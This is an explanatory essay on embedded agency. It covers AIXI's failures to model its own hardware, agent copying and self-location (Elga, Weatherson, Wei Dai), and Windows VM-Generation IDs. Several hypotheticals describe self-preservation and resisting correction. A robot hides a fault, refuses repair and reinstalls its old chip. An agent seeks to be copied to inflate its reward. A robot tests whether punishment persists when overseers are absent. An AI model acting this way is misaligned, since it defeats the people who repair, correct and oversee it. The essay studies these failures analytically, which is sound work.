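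He also expects a good predictor to learn that people deliver the punishments. If a hand moves toward a button just before each punishment, the robot has reason to test whether the cliff is still unpleasant when nobody is there. It will find nothing unpleasant about the cliff until it falls.

Xia next proposes changing what the robot believes. The designers could delete every hypothesis in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death, but they would need a list of those signs. Bensinger doubts that anyone could write down every picture a camera might record just before its destruction. Or the designers could put the robot in a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it would fear returning there. Bensinger thinks the false belief that it could return would affect the robot's other predictions in ways nobody could foresee. If the robot ever tested the belief, it would also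 find out that the belief was false.

These objections are strongest against a very capable agent that models its trainers and looks for exceptions to what they taught it, and much weaker against a warehouse robot that loses reward when it bumps into a shelf. Wyeth, who defends a modified version of AIXI, says that designers can supply something like pain without defining the agent's body, by having sensors lower the reward when they detect a hard impact. Human experience gives his side some support, since people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly even though they know they have bodies.

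### The heat of thinking

The agent can also affect the world in ways that its output channel doesn't record. Soares shows this with the Heating Up game, in which an agent stands in front of a box with ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, which is all the box is supposed to give any agent. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but the agent can perform X only if it can reverse a hash, which means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output. This usually requires an enormous number of guesses. The box also contains a thermometer, and it destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

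An agent that overheats gets 0, whichever action it takes. An agent that stays cool gets 1 for P and 10 for X. Suppose two robots both perform X, but only one has a cooling system good enough to keep it from overheating. That robot gets 10 and the other gets 0. In Hutter's framework, an environment is a program that takes in actions and gives back observations and rewards. Such a program would receive X from both robots and have no basis for rewarding them differently. Soares concludes that no environment in the framework represents this game.

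AIXI's planning has the same flaw. To evaluate X, AIXI feeds X into each of its hypotheses and adds up the predicted rewards, but none of the hypotheses includes the work of finding X. A physical approximation of AIXI would probably overheat even if it settled for P, because it does the same huge calculation before every action.

Heat could be added to the list of output channels, but the agent couldn't set it independently of the others. Whether the agent can perform a given action and stay cool depends on its hardware and on how it searches for the answer. To specify which combinations of outputs are possible, the designers would have to find the agent's hardware in the environment and work out what it could have done, which the fixed channels were supposed to make unnecessary.

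Soares describes another version of the game in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, with two players, Rob and Omega. If both cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can instead exploit Omega and get 3 while Omega gets 0, but he needs a long computation to find out how. If Omega defects, both get 1. A suspicious Omega watches Rob's temperature and defects whenever it rises, so Rob does best if he cooperates without thinking hard. Rob can't do this if he is running AIXItl, because with *l* set at 1,000 bits, AIXItl has roughly 10³⁰¹ programs to consider and can't choose to skip them for one round.

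A commenter proposes that Rob should run hot in every round while mostly cooperating, so that Omega can't learn anything from his temperature. AIXItl always runs hot, so it would follow half of this plan by accident. But the plan works only if Omega eventually ignores the thermometer, and by assumption, Omega never does.

### Two ways to wire AIXItl into a robot

In the heat example, the agent's program matters because running it has a side effect. It may also matter because other agents care about the program itself. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* tests this in Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot carries a simple computer. The computer's registers (memory slots) are part of the simulated world, so other robots can read them.

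In Soares's Precommitment game, Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1 and Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, the player scores the value of whatever the robots in the left cell are carrying. Omega will swap cargoes only if it can be sure that Rob will drop his. It can't simulate Rob's whole computer, so it reads the first eight registers and trades only if they contain a short program that will drop the cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

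A tiny program written for this game wins the $100 easily. Soares asks whether a general learner could discover how to win, so he lets the game repeat as often as necessary and keeps Rob's memory between rounds. He considers two ways to connect AIXItl to Rob's body.

In the obvious wiring, AIXItl receives its input from Rob's input register and writes its actions to Rob's output register, which drives the motors. It can then move, lift and drop things, but it can't change the registers that hold its own program. Whenever Omega looks, it finds AIXItl in those registers and refuses to trade. Neither more training nor a larger AIXItl helps.

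The alternative is to connect AIXItl's output channel to the program registers. AIXItl can then write the short program that Omega wants to see, but this overwrites AIXItl, and whatever runs next is a different agent. The results that make AIXItl attractive, such as the guarantee that its model of the environment improves with more data, no longer apply. Soares points out that the new program might not model its environment at all. One commenter expects that AIXItl would rewrite itself into something useless long before it learned enough to avoid this.

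So the motor wiring prevents AIXItl from modifying itself, and the program wiring removes the guarantees that made it worth using. To get around this, another commenter suggests having AIXItl output a complete program. The robot would save a backup of AIXItl, run the program until it finished and then restore the backup. Omega inspects only eight registers, so the backup could be stored in one of the others. This looks workable, and Soares agrees that some variant of AIXItl could probably succeed. But the designer has to know in advance that the robot's program is stored in registers, that overwriting it is dangerous and where a copy would be safe. AIXItl learns none of this, and the commenter admits that it still wouldn't understand that it could die or that something might interfere with the backup.

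Some readers of Bensinger's essay saw the blind spot as a safety feature. A Cartesian system that tried to seize more computing power might start by reprogramming the nearest computer, its own, and destroy itself before it did any harm. Bensinger doesn't want to rely on this. He thinks such systems are more likely to fail to become generally intelligent, while other developers build something less tidy and more dangerous. He also says he doesn't understand their mistakes well enough to predict them. A Cartesian agent might, for instance, tamper with its own camera and mistake the result for a change in the world.

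### What the agent can learn from its camera

Hutter thinks the anvil problem won't matter much in practice. When someone writes on paper, they see their own hand holding the pen. In the same way, AIXI would observe its own actions through its camera and form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the actions. He also points out that people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly got along fine.

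In his dialogue, Bensinger considers giving AIXI a sensor pointed at its own memory. AIXI could learn to predict the sensor's readings, but it would still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories, so it would never expect damage to its body, such as from a falling anvil, to corrupt those memories. Soares says that AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to keep a cosmic ray from altering the code that does its learning.

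A critic commenting on Soares's essay argued that AIXI could learn a detailed simulation of the room, including the robot that runs AIXI. He later found where this self-model fails. On the usual reading of AIXI's formula, the planner places whichever action it is considering on the simulated robot's output wire. The signal doesn't come from the simulated computer, so it would still appear on the wire if a laser in the simulation cut the robot in half.

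Wyeth has looked for a version of AIXI that avoids this problem. He and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before they realized that they were completing AIXI's definition in different ways. The definition specifies what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after an action it wouldn't have chosen, for example because an electrode in its hardware moved the wrong arm.

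The simplest extension keeps the odd action in the record and continues from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's bad moves reveal nothing about the rules of the game, and AIXI likewise learns nothing about its own vulnerability from the electrode.

In Wyeth's preferred version, the agent recomputes what it would have done at each past step and attributes any difference from what it actually did to the environment. Suppose engineers apply a weak current and the left arm moves when the calculation called for the right. The agent now has evidence that the physics of its hardware affects what its body does. It can then infer that an anvil would permanently interfere with its actions and reduce its rewards. Wyeth proves that if a computable process interferes with this agent's actions, the agent does as well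 as an ordinary AIXI would in an environment with the same interference built into its rules.

This solves much of the anvil problem, but only for an agent whose engineers have already tampered with it harmlessly. The proof also assumes that the agent always correctly calculates what it would have done. A real machine would use the same hardware for that calculation, and an electrode that can move the wrong arm could presumably disrupt the calculation too.

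### Treating actions as data

Wyeth's repair still gives the agent's choices a special status, since no hypothesis explains them. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, called joint AIXI, that removes this special status. Ordinary AIXI uses programs that take its actions as given and predict its percepts, while joint AIXI uses programs that predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if the same laws produced both. This is the most direct way to put AIXI's behavior inside its own world-model, and researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

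As a result, the agent's own actions become evidence about the world. A program that predicted the agent's latest action gains weight, so its predictions about the next percept count for more. In ordinary AIXI, only percepts can change a program's weight.

Joint AIXI isn't computable, so no program on its list produces exactly the actions that it will take. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent sends a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's predictor learns this rule whatever the actions are. But they prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on the rule, and the probability it assigns to the full run of rewards shrinks toward zero. No computer program could generate that sequence of actions, but the failure is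 still surprising because the rule is so simple.

The failure disappears if the predictor rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. It then learns every deterministic environment in the class that AIXI considers, as long as the interaction continues, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would ever produce the sequence that defeats the unscaled predictor.

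Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the amount by which the predictor's probabilities fall short of 1 as its estimate of the chance that it will die. If they are right, the rescaling that lets the predictor learn also removes this estimate, because it makes the probabilities always add up to 1.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the 2025 paper on worlds that contain a second AIXI, extends the same idea to several agents. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so they start out uncertain about both themselves and the world. Suppose two robots run the same program, and each must decide whether to help the other at a small loss to itself. An agent that treats the other robot's choice as independent of its own will not help. An agent that predicts its own actions can consider the hypothesis that one program produces both choices. If it finds itself helping,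 that is evidence that the other robot will help too. The paper shows that such agents can cooperate in ways that agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment cannot. It also shows that idealized versions, which start from Solomonoff's prior, can predict one another consistently.

Both joint AIXI and these agents still learn from a record that contains only actions and percepts. Heat or a changed number in memory affects their predictions only through its effect on that record. Orseau and Ring go further and model the agent as a stretch of bits on the environment's tape, but Wyeth and Hutter think this model assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

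## Which machine is the agent after it has been copied?

When an engineer copies an agent's program and memory to another machine, the self-pointer is copied too. Both machines then hold the same record of which machine the agent is. The type of pointer (absolute, relative or tied to the program) determines whether that record is false on one of them and whether the copies work for the same reward.

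### One memory in two robots

Suppose unit 0417 has worked in the warehouse for a year. An engineer copies its whole memory into unit 0418 and switches both robots on, with 0417 in aisle 4 and 0418 in aisle 9. Each robot has a reward register that goes up by 1 when that robot delivers a parcel.

With an absolute pointer, the memory contains something like "I am unit 0417, and my reward is in the register on 0417's memory chip". The copy in 0418 holds the same sentence and can't revise it. To plan a delivery, it looks up 0417 on the map and works out a route from aisle 4. But the copy is in aisle 9, so following that route takes it into a wall. It also tries to raise the number in 0417's register. If its software reads whatever register is at the usual address, it will see 0418's number go up after a delivery and conclude that 0417's number rose.

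The sentence stipulates both the agent's identity and its reward, and the stipulation about identity causes most of the problems. If the designers hard-code only the reward, the copy in 0418 can find out where it is. It will then act as 0417's assistant and pass its parcels to 0417, because only 0417's deliveries count. This behavior is odd but coherent, and a designer might want it for backup copies that exist to serve one original.

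With a relative pointer, the memory refers to "the machine I am running on" and "the register I read from", so each copy works for its own register. The copy in 0418 still remembers being in aisle 4 and has to look around or try its wheels before it can place itself on the map, but nothing in its design prevents it from getting the right answer. The drawback is that the robots are now rivals, and either would take a parcel from the other even though they have the same code and memories.

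If the pointer refers to the program, the two robots count as one agent with two bodies, and a delivery by either is equally good. But copying alone can then change the reward. If 0417's register stood at 300 when the engineer copied it, 0418's register also starts at 300, and the total doubles without a delivery. An agent that maximizes the total therefore has a reason to get itself copied again. The designers can prevent this by counting only deliveries made after the copying, but they still have to choose between the total and the average. Suppose one robot delivers five parcels a day, while two robots get in each other's way and deliver four each. The total rises from 5 to 8 and the average falls from 5 to 4, so the agent has a reason to be copied only if it maximizes the total.

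A shared goal can make copies easier to manage. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) studies a learner that can duplicate itself. In the problem it examines, the learner can ignore the combined state of all its copies and has to choose actions jointly only when it duplicates. Even in a simple grid world, the paper's algorithm found patterns of copying that would be hard to write by hand.

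How many agents there are after copying is a separate question, and it may matter legally. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that test, the type of pointer should affect the count. Seventeen instances that each want their own register to rise have seventeen different desires, while instances that all want the same total have at least that desire in common.

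### Ten copies and a button

A false belief about identity can lead to a bad outcome even when all the copies want the same thing. Suppose an engineer copies the agent on machine 7 to nine other machines, and each of the ten machines has a button. Pressing the button on machine 7 adds 10 to a total that every copy wants to raise, and pressing any other button subtracts 2.

If the design hard-codes "I am machine 7", all ten copies are certain of it. Each expects to add 10, so each presses. The result is

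10 − (9 × 2) = −8.

Now suppose each copy knows about the copying, can't tell which machine it is on, and gives each machine a probability of 1/10. Pressing then has an expected value of

(1/10 × 10) + (9/10 × −2) = −0.8,

so every copy declines and the total stays at 0. Pressing is worthwhile only for a copy whose credence (its degree of confidence) that it is machine 7 is above 1/6. With five machines, uncertain copies would be right to press, because the total would come to 10 − 8 = 2. With six they would break even.

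Declining still gives up the 10 that machine 7 could have earned. If each copy could read a serial number on its case, only machine 7 would press. That would be worth 10 to the group, so each copy should be willing to give up as much as 1 to see its number. A copy with the hard-coded belief would give up nothing, because it expects to learn nothing from the number. If it saw a 3 on its case, it would have to conclude that the label was wrong.

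The copy on machine 7 is still right about which machine it is, and before the copying, its certainty meant it didn't have to check. Copying made the program wrong on nine other machines without making the program itself any worse, and it may have no way to detect that it was copied.

A designer can reach the same conclusion without asking what any copy should believe. Barring random choices, ten copies of a program will all do the same thing when given the same input, so the designer only has to compare the total payoff of a program that presses (−8) with that of one that doesn't (0). This shortcut works only if the payoffs go into a shared total. If each payoff goes into the register of the machine that earned it, and each copy counts only its own register, then each copy needs a belief about which machine it is.

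### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Adam Elga, 2004) bears on what a copy should believe if it has no serial number to look at. In it, a villain in an impregnable battlestation on the moon is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false messages, tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put it in a replica of the battlestation. Dup is having exactly the same experiences as he is, including reading this message. If Dup acts to surrender within ten minutes, the force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him.

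Dr. Evil is selfish and doesn't care what happens to duplicates. He could therefore decide that he is certainly Dr. Evil, that Dup will be just as certain and wrong, and that this is Dup's bad luck. A hard-coded absolute pointer would produce the same attitude. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, and his case comes down to these steps:

1. Dr. Evil is sure that two people are in exactly the mental state he is in now.
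2. His memories can't tell him which of the two he is, because Dup has the same memories. He can trust them as a record of Dr. Evil's life, but not as proof that he is the one who lived it.
3. If two predicaments belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside, a rational person gives them equal credence.
4. So he should give a credence of 1/2 to being Dup.
5. His evil plans aren't worth that much risk of torture, so he should surrender.

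Elga calls the third step Indifference. If it were not restricted to a single possible world, it would require everyone to be as confident of being a deluded brain in a vat as of living an ordinary life. Ordinary skeptical hypotheses are claims about what the world contains, but Dr. Evil already accepts that the world contains both himself and Dup, and he is unsure only about his place in it.

To defend Indifference, Elga uses a man named Al, whom researchers duplicate while he sleeps. Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about Al's confidence in heads when he wakes up:

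- It should be 10 percent.
- It should still be 10 percent on the supposition that he is Al.
- It should still be 10 percent on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By the second claim, "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al", and by the third, so is "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a total probability of 90 percent, each gets 45 percent. "Heads and I am Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al's confidence that he is Al is therefore 45 plus 5, or 50 percent.

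Only the third claim is controversial. Elga argues for it by changing the experiment so that only one person wakes up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes up knows that one of the two combinations in the third claim is true. Elga says he has learned nothing about the coin since the night before, so his confidence in heads should stay at 10 percent. If he could rely on his memories of being Al, he could conclude with relief that he was Al and had escaped the coma. But then Al would know in advance that whoever woke up would be entitled to conclude this, even though there was a 90 percent chance that Al would be in a coma.

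### Does the copy have to be indifferent?

The third claim comes close to assuming what Elga wants to prove. Suppose Al wakes up after the original experiment 90 percent sure that he is Al. "Heads and I am Al" then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and "tails and I am the duplicate" has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Given that one of the two is true, his confidence in heads should be 50 percent. It stays at 10 percent only if he started out evenly divided about who he is. The argument can therefore persuade only people who find the answer about the coma plausible for some other reason.

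Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues against the same step with a story about a horse race. Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, so she gives each number a probability of 1/6, but she has no idea how likely each horse is to win. Then she learns that Mack has won his bet. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and since she has no basis for a probability that horse 2 won, she no longer has one for the die landing on 2. In the same way, when Al wakes up he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no basis for a probability that he is Al, he no longer has one for the coin landing heads.

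Weatherson objects more generally that Indifference turns ignorance into a precise probability. A player at a fair roulette wheel has good reason to assign 1/37 to each slot, but nobody has comparable grounds for assigning a number to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Where such grounds are missing, he would represent a belief by a range of probabilities. Dr. Evil could then treat "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am Dup" alike without giving either a probability of 1/2, by giving both the range from 0.4 to 0.6, or even from 0 to 1.

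In the ten-machine case, suppose each copy's credence that it is machine 7 ranges from 0.05 to 0.3. The expected value of pressing then ranges from −1.4 to +1.6, so the calculation no longer determines whether the copy should press. The designer's comparison of whole programs still does, because it uses no credences.

An engineer also has a practical reason to accept Elga's answer about the coma. If researchers ran that experiment a thousand times, about a hundred of the people who woke up would be Al. A policy of saying "10 percent heads" would match this record, while trusting one's memories would be wrong about nine hundred times. This won't satisfy Weatherson, who asks what Al's evidence supports on a single morning. But a designer who writes one program for many copies is choosing a policy, and can judge it by its record across all of them.

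Some of Weatherson's other objections have less force for machines than for people. In one, he imagines a thousand copies of a student named Dakota in colored cells, each almost the same shade as the next. Since no copy can tell her own cell from its neighbor, Indifference seems to make each pair of neighbors equally likely. Repeating this reasoning from cell to cell makes a copy in a bright green cell as likely to be in the red cell as in the green one. Weatherson thinks Elga has good replies. The puzzle hardly arises for a robot with digital sensors, because two readings are either identical strings of bits or different ones.

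His example of Morgan, who has infinitely many duplicates, is harder for Elga to answer. Indifference gives every serial number a probability of zero, although Morgan is certain to have one of them. This violates countable additivity, a standard rule that requires the probabilities of the separate serial numbers to add up to 1. There will never be infinitely many robots, but the example does count against treating Indifference as a basic law of rational belief.

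Weatherson also notes that Elga assumes people in matching mental states have the same evidence. Some philosophers hold that a person's evidence consists of what they know. On their view, the real Dr. Evil may know that he is on the moon, but Dup can't know this because it is false of him. This idea is of little use to a designer, because a program can't act differently depending on whether the agent knows something or only seems to know it, unless the two copies differ in some bit that the program can read.

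Under Elga's principle, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his own mental state and all facing torture if they surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains, and would refuse to surrender. The defense force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and so on. Elga says it makes him uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth should depend on such a "brain race". Similarly, in the button case, anyone who wants machine 7 to stop pressing can start nine copies and make sure that machine 7 hears about them. A hard-coded pointer prevents this manipulation, but only because no evidence can change the pointer, even when the evidence is accurate.

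### Whose reward counts before the copying?

The discussion so far has assumed that the copying has already happened. An agent that expects to be copied also has to decide now which future rewards to work for. Before the copying, "the register I read from" refers to one register. Afterwards, two processes read two registers, and the phrase doesn't settle whether the original agent should care about one of them or both.

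In a reply under *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai gives an example in which every obvious answer causes problems. An egoist, whose only goal is its own pleasure, is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

Suppose the egoist regards both copies as its future self and thinks it is equally likely to find itself as either. If the chooser takes the 1 unit, the egoist expects 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. If the chooser gives the other copy 2 units, it expects 1/2 × 2 = 1. So before the copying, it hopes the chooser will give. But once the chooser exists, it is an egoist too, and it takes the 1 unit because it would get nothing by giving.

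The egoist's preferences conflict because "me" covered both copies when it made the plan but covers only one when it's time to act. It hasn't made a mistake or learned anything surprising. Treating only the copy on the original machine as its future self doesn't help, because the plan would then require the copy on the new machine to give, and that copy wouldn't follow it.

The table shows how each kind of pointer handles the choice when an agent on machine A has been copied to machine B. Pleasure is a number in a register, and the two machines are equally likely to get the choice.

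| Pointer | Plan before copying | If A gets the choice | If B gets the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's register, copies can learn where they are | A takes, B gives | takes 1 | gives 2 |
| A's register, both copies certain they are A | A takes, B gives | takes 1 | takes 1, which lands in B's register |
| "The register I read from" | whoever chooses gives | takes 1 | takes 1 |
| All runs of the program, added up | whoever chooses gives | gives 2 | gives 2 |

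An absolute pointer to the reward keeps the plan stable as long as the agent doesn't also have a fixed belief about its own location. If it does, the copy on B intends to serve A but deprives A of 2 units. Only the relative pointer makes the copies knowingly abandon the plan.

Dai concludes that the egoist would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent before the copying. It could, for example, replace "my pleasure" with a fixed description of what to maximize. If it does this before the copying, both copies will have the same goal, but if each copy waits until afterwards, each will fix a goal that favors itself.

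His original post raises the same difficulty with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for money, and on heads it pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent like AIXI refuses to pay once it has seen tails, although before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays. One reader saw no right answer to the puzzle, and Dai offered the copying example as a clearer case.

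Dai doesn't claim that people should respond by freezing their goals. A person might instead decide that becoming selfish was the error, and go back to the values they had before they learned which individual they were. Someone who went back all the way would no longer be selfish. Dai says he doesn't know what to conclude.

If both copies choose at the same time, the self-predicting agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* could have a selfish reason to give, because two givers get 2 each and two takers get only 1 each. They lack that reason when only one copy chooses, because the other makes no decision that could match it.

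An outside authority can also decide who benefits. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes three sets of rules a market could apply when an agent that sells a planning service is copied. Under ordinary market rules, the copy is a new supplier that takes on jobs and keeps the payment. Under a licensing rule, the original owner keeps the rights, and the copy is a temporary worker that has no account and disappears after the job. Under a succession rule, the copy inherits the original's commitments but not its money. A job binds the whole family of copies until one of them does it and gets paid. The computation is the same in all three cases, so someone who examined only the program's activity couldn't tell who was owed the money.

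### How a Windows server finds out that it is a copy

Network engineers have faced a limited version of this problem for years, and Microsoft has a working fix. A domain controller is a server that stores a company's user accounts and passwords. Large networks have several, which exchange changes to stay up to date. Many run as virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software by a program called a hypervisor. An administrator can copy a virtual machine or return it to an earlier saved state, called a snapshot.

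Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* explains that each controller labels its changes with an InvocationID, which identifies that controller's database, and an update number that always increases. The other controllers record the highest number they have received under each InvocationID and request only later changes. This works as long as a controller never uses the same number twice, but a controller restored from a snapshot has no record of the numbers it used after the snapshot was taken, so it may use them again.

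Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Architecture* gives an example. An administrator takes a snapshot of a controller, DC1, when its InvocationID is A and its update number is 100. DC1 then adds 100 users, reaches 200 and sends the changes to DC2, which records that it has received everything from A up to 200. The administrator then restores the snapshot, which returns DC1 to 100, and DC1 makes 150 new changes, numbered 101 to 250. Without a safeguard, DC2 would treat numbers 101 to 200 as already received and skip those 100 new changes. New accounts could be missing from DC2, and changed passwords might not work there. Often no error would appear in the logs.

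The repair uses a number called the VM-Generation ID, which the hypervisor gives the virtual machine and changes whenever someone restores or clones the machine. DC1 stores the last value in its own database and compares it with the current value before committing a change. After the restoration the two values differ, so DC1 gives itself a new InvocationID, B. DC2 has received no changes under B, so it requests all of them. DC1 gets the 100 users it lost back from DC2.

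DC1 also throws away its reserved block of numbers for labeling new accounts. Otherwise a controller and its clone could give the same number to two different people.

In the terms used for the robots, the stored value is an old record of which machine this is, and the current value is a relative reference, "whatever my hypervisor shows me now". The controller keeps its fixed record but acts on it only if a fresh reading matches. An agent on the ten machines could make the same check before pressing the button. If the original, machine 7, kept its number and the nine clones got new ones, the clones would find a mismatch and not press. Only machine 7 would press, and the total would be 10 instead of −8.

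A controller can detect from a mismatch that its record is out of date, but not which machine it now is. A clone gets its new name from a configuration file left by an administrator or from another controller that generates a name, and it needs permission to join the network. If the hypervisor's number has changed but there is no file, the controller protects its update numbers and then keeps running under the original's identity. Microsoft advises administrators to take such a duplicate off the network as soon as possible. If there is a file but the hypervisor supplies no number, the controller starts in a repair mode. If there is neither a file nor a number, it starts normally and may be an undetected duplicate.

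### What the repair assumes about the issuer

The virtual machine can't check whether the hypervisor has changed the number after a cloning. If the hypervisor fails to change it, or an operator prevents the change, the stored and current values match and the clone carries on as the original. The method also covers only events that the hypervisor detects. *Active Directory Virtualization Safeguards with VM-GenerationID on VMware vSphere* (2019) warns that changes made directly to the storage don't trigger the safeguard. Neither does moving a controller to or from a hypervisor that doesn't support the number.

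The issuer also decides what counts as the same machine. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, a specification for the number, requires it to change when a virtual machine is cloned, restored from a snapshot or backup, or switched to a standby system after a disaster. It must stay the same when the virtual machine pauses, restarts or moves to another physical computer while running. An agent that relied on this number would identify itself with one unbroken history of a virtual machine, not with a piece of hardware. That suits a database that must never reuse an update number, but it would be the wrong rule for a robot that needs to know which wheels it is driving, because the number would stay the same when the program moved from one body to another.

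Timing can cause errors even when the issuer is honest. Microsoft's guide *Virtual machine generation identifier* tells programmers to have their programs read the number again before every sensitive operation. It adds that the number can change after the driver reads it but before the program receives it, so the program may act on an old value. Programs can request a notification when the number changes, which ensures that they eventually detect the change, though perhaps after they have acted.

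Finally, the issuer must never give two machines the same number. The UAPI specification calls for 128 random bits, which makes an accidental match extremely unlikely if the bits are really random. In a 2020 message to the Linux kernel mailing list, a developer objected that such a number "cannot be more unique than the source that feeds" it. If two hypervisors scramble the output of simple counters that start from the same value, they will issue the same identifiers in the same order. He had once found that his internet gateway shared its supposedly unique security key with 89 other machines. An issuer copied along with the state of its random number generator has the same problem as the agents it was meant to tell apart, since the two copies can issue identical numbers.

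## What happens when the designated hardware is repaired, replaced or extended?

Repairs can make a robot's self-pointer wrong even if nobody copies the robot. Over ten years in the warehouse, unit 0417 might get new wheels, a new computer and a sensor its designers never planned for. Some of these changes only make the robot stop a meter short, but others can give it a reason to keep the technician away.

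### A new part

Suppose a technician replaces both wheels and their motors. The configuration file assigns port 3 to the left wheel, and port 3 now drives the new left motor, so this relative pointer stays correct without an edit. But the robot's beliefs about its wheels may be out of date. If the old wheels measured 50 centimeters around and the new ones measure 45, a robot that still relies on the old measurement will turn its wheels 20 times to drive 10 meters and travel only 9 meters.

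An absolute pointer still refers to the old part after the robot has lost it. Suppose the robot is designed to assume that its pictures come from the camera with serial number 5520, and the technician throws that camera into a scrap bin and fits another. The robot keeps receiving pictures of aisle 4. If it learns where camera 5520 is but can't revise the pointer, it has to explain how a camera in a bin can see aisle 4. It might conclude that someone has moved the bin to aisle 4, or that the report about the bin was false. Either way, it gives up a true belief to keep a false one. If it wants to protect its eyesight, it will guard the bin with the old camera instead of protecting the new one.

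A goal that mentions the hardware causes more serious trouble, because it can give the robot a reason to refuse repairs. Suppose the robot receives 5 units of reward a day, the memory chip that holds its reward register will fail in 30 days, and a new chip would last 300. If the goal is to raise the number on the old chip, refusing the repair is worth 30 × 5 = 150, and accepting it is worth 0 because later rewards will not change the number on the removed chip. If the goal refers to whichever register the robot reads from, accepting is worth 300 × 5 = 1,500.

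The robot with the absolute goal therefore has a reason to hide the fault and, after the repair, to take the old chip out of the drawer and reinstall it. It could do this without fearing death, but it would have to know what technicians do and which chip it depends on. A simple warehouse robot wouldn't know this, so it would let the technician do the repair.

### A move to another machine

Engineers also move running programs from one computer to another and then switch off the first. After a program moves from machine A to machine B, the sentence "I am machine A" is false wherever the program runs, whereas copying would have left it true on machine A. An agent that can't revise the sentence will watch machine A's temperature and power supply. It may object when the company sells machine A, and ignore smoke coming from machine B, where it now runs.

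The relative pointer "the machine I am running on" stays correct after the move if the program looks up the answer again. But programs often look up such a value once, when they start, and store the result to save time. The stored result then works as an absolute pointer and still refers to the old machine, even if the designers intended a relative pointer. The identification number that virtual domain controllers check wouldn't reveal the error, because a move doesn't change that number.

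A pointer to the program also works after the agent moves to new hardware, but it may fail after a bug fix. Read strictly, "every process that runs this program" excludes the corrected version, so an agent whose goal contains that phrase has a reason to keep the bug. The designers could include later versions, but then they would have to decide how much of the code can change before it counts as a different program.

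### A theory without a fixed boundary

All these cases arise because the design permanently designates part of the world as the agent's. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) drop this fixed designation in two stages.

In the usual framework, an agent has a policy, a rule that determines its next action from what it has observed, and the policy is not part of the environment. Orseau and Ring start by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, and call the result a space-embedded agent. At each step, the agent's current policy outputs a proposed policy for the next step, and the environment determines which policy the agent will actually have. It might leave the proposed policy unchanged, change one line or erase everything.

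The environment can then write an observation directly into the agent's memory, so the agent doesn't need separate input and output channels. Technicians are part of the environment too, so the agent can in principle predict that they will give it new sensors or more efficient code. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI and AIXItl can't make such a prediction even in principle.

When an agent's code is part of the environment, then for any given agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent that learns from reward can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

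A space-embedded agent still relies on an ideal computer outside the world to compute its next move instantly. For a space-time-embedded agent, the environment computes the move, by the same laws that govern everything else in it. A slow chip therefore limits the agent's thinking without a separate time limit in the theory, and the agent can plan to improve the chip.

Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the best program to start with:

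$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, and $\Pi^{\tilde{l}}$ is the set of programs at most $\tilde{l}$ bits long. The limit applies only at the start.
- $\pi_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, including its code and memory, and $\Pi$ is the set of possible states.
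- $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of states before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including step $t$.
- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment produces state $\pi_t$ after those earlier states.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility of the sequence so far, a number from 0 to 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight that step $t$ gets in the total. The weights of all steps add up to 1.
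- $V$ is the expected weighted utility of everything still to come, and $\pi^*$ is the initial program for which it is highest.

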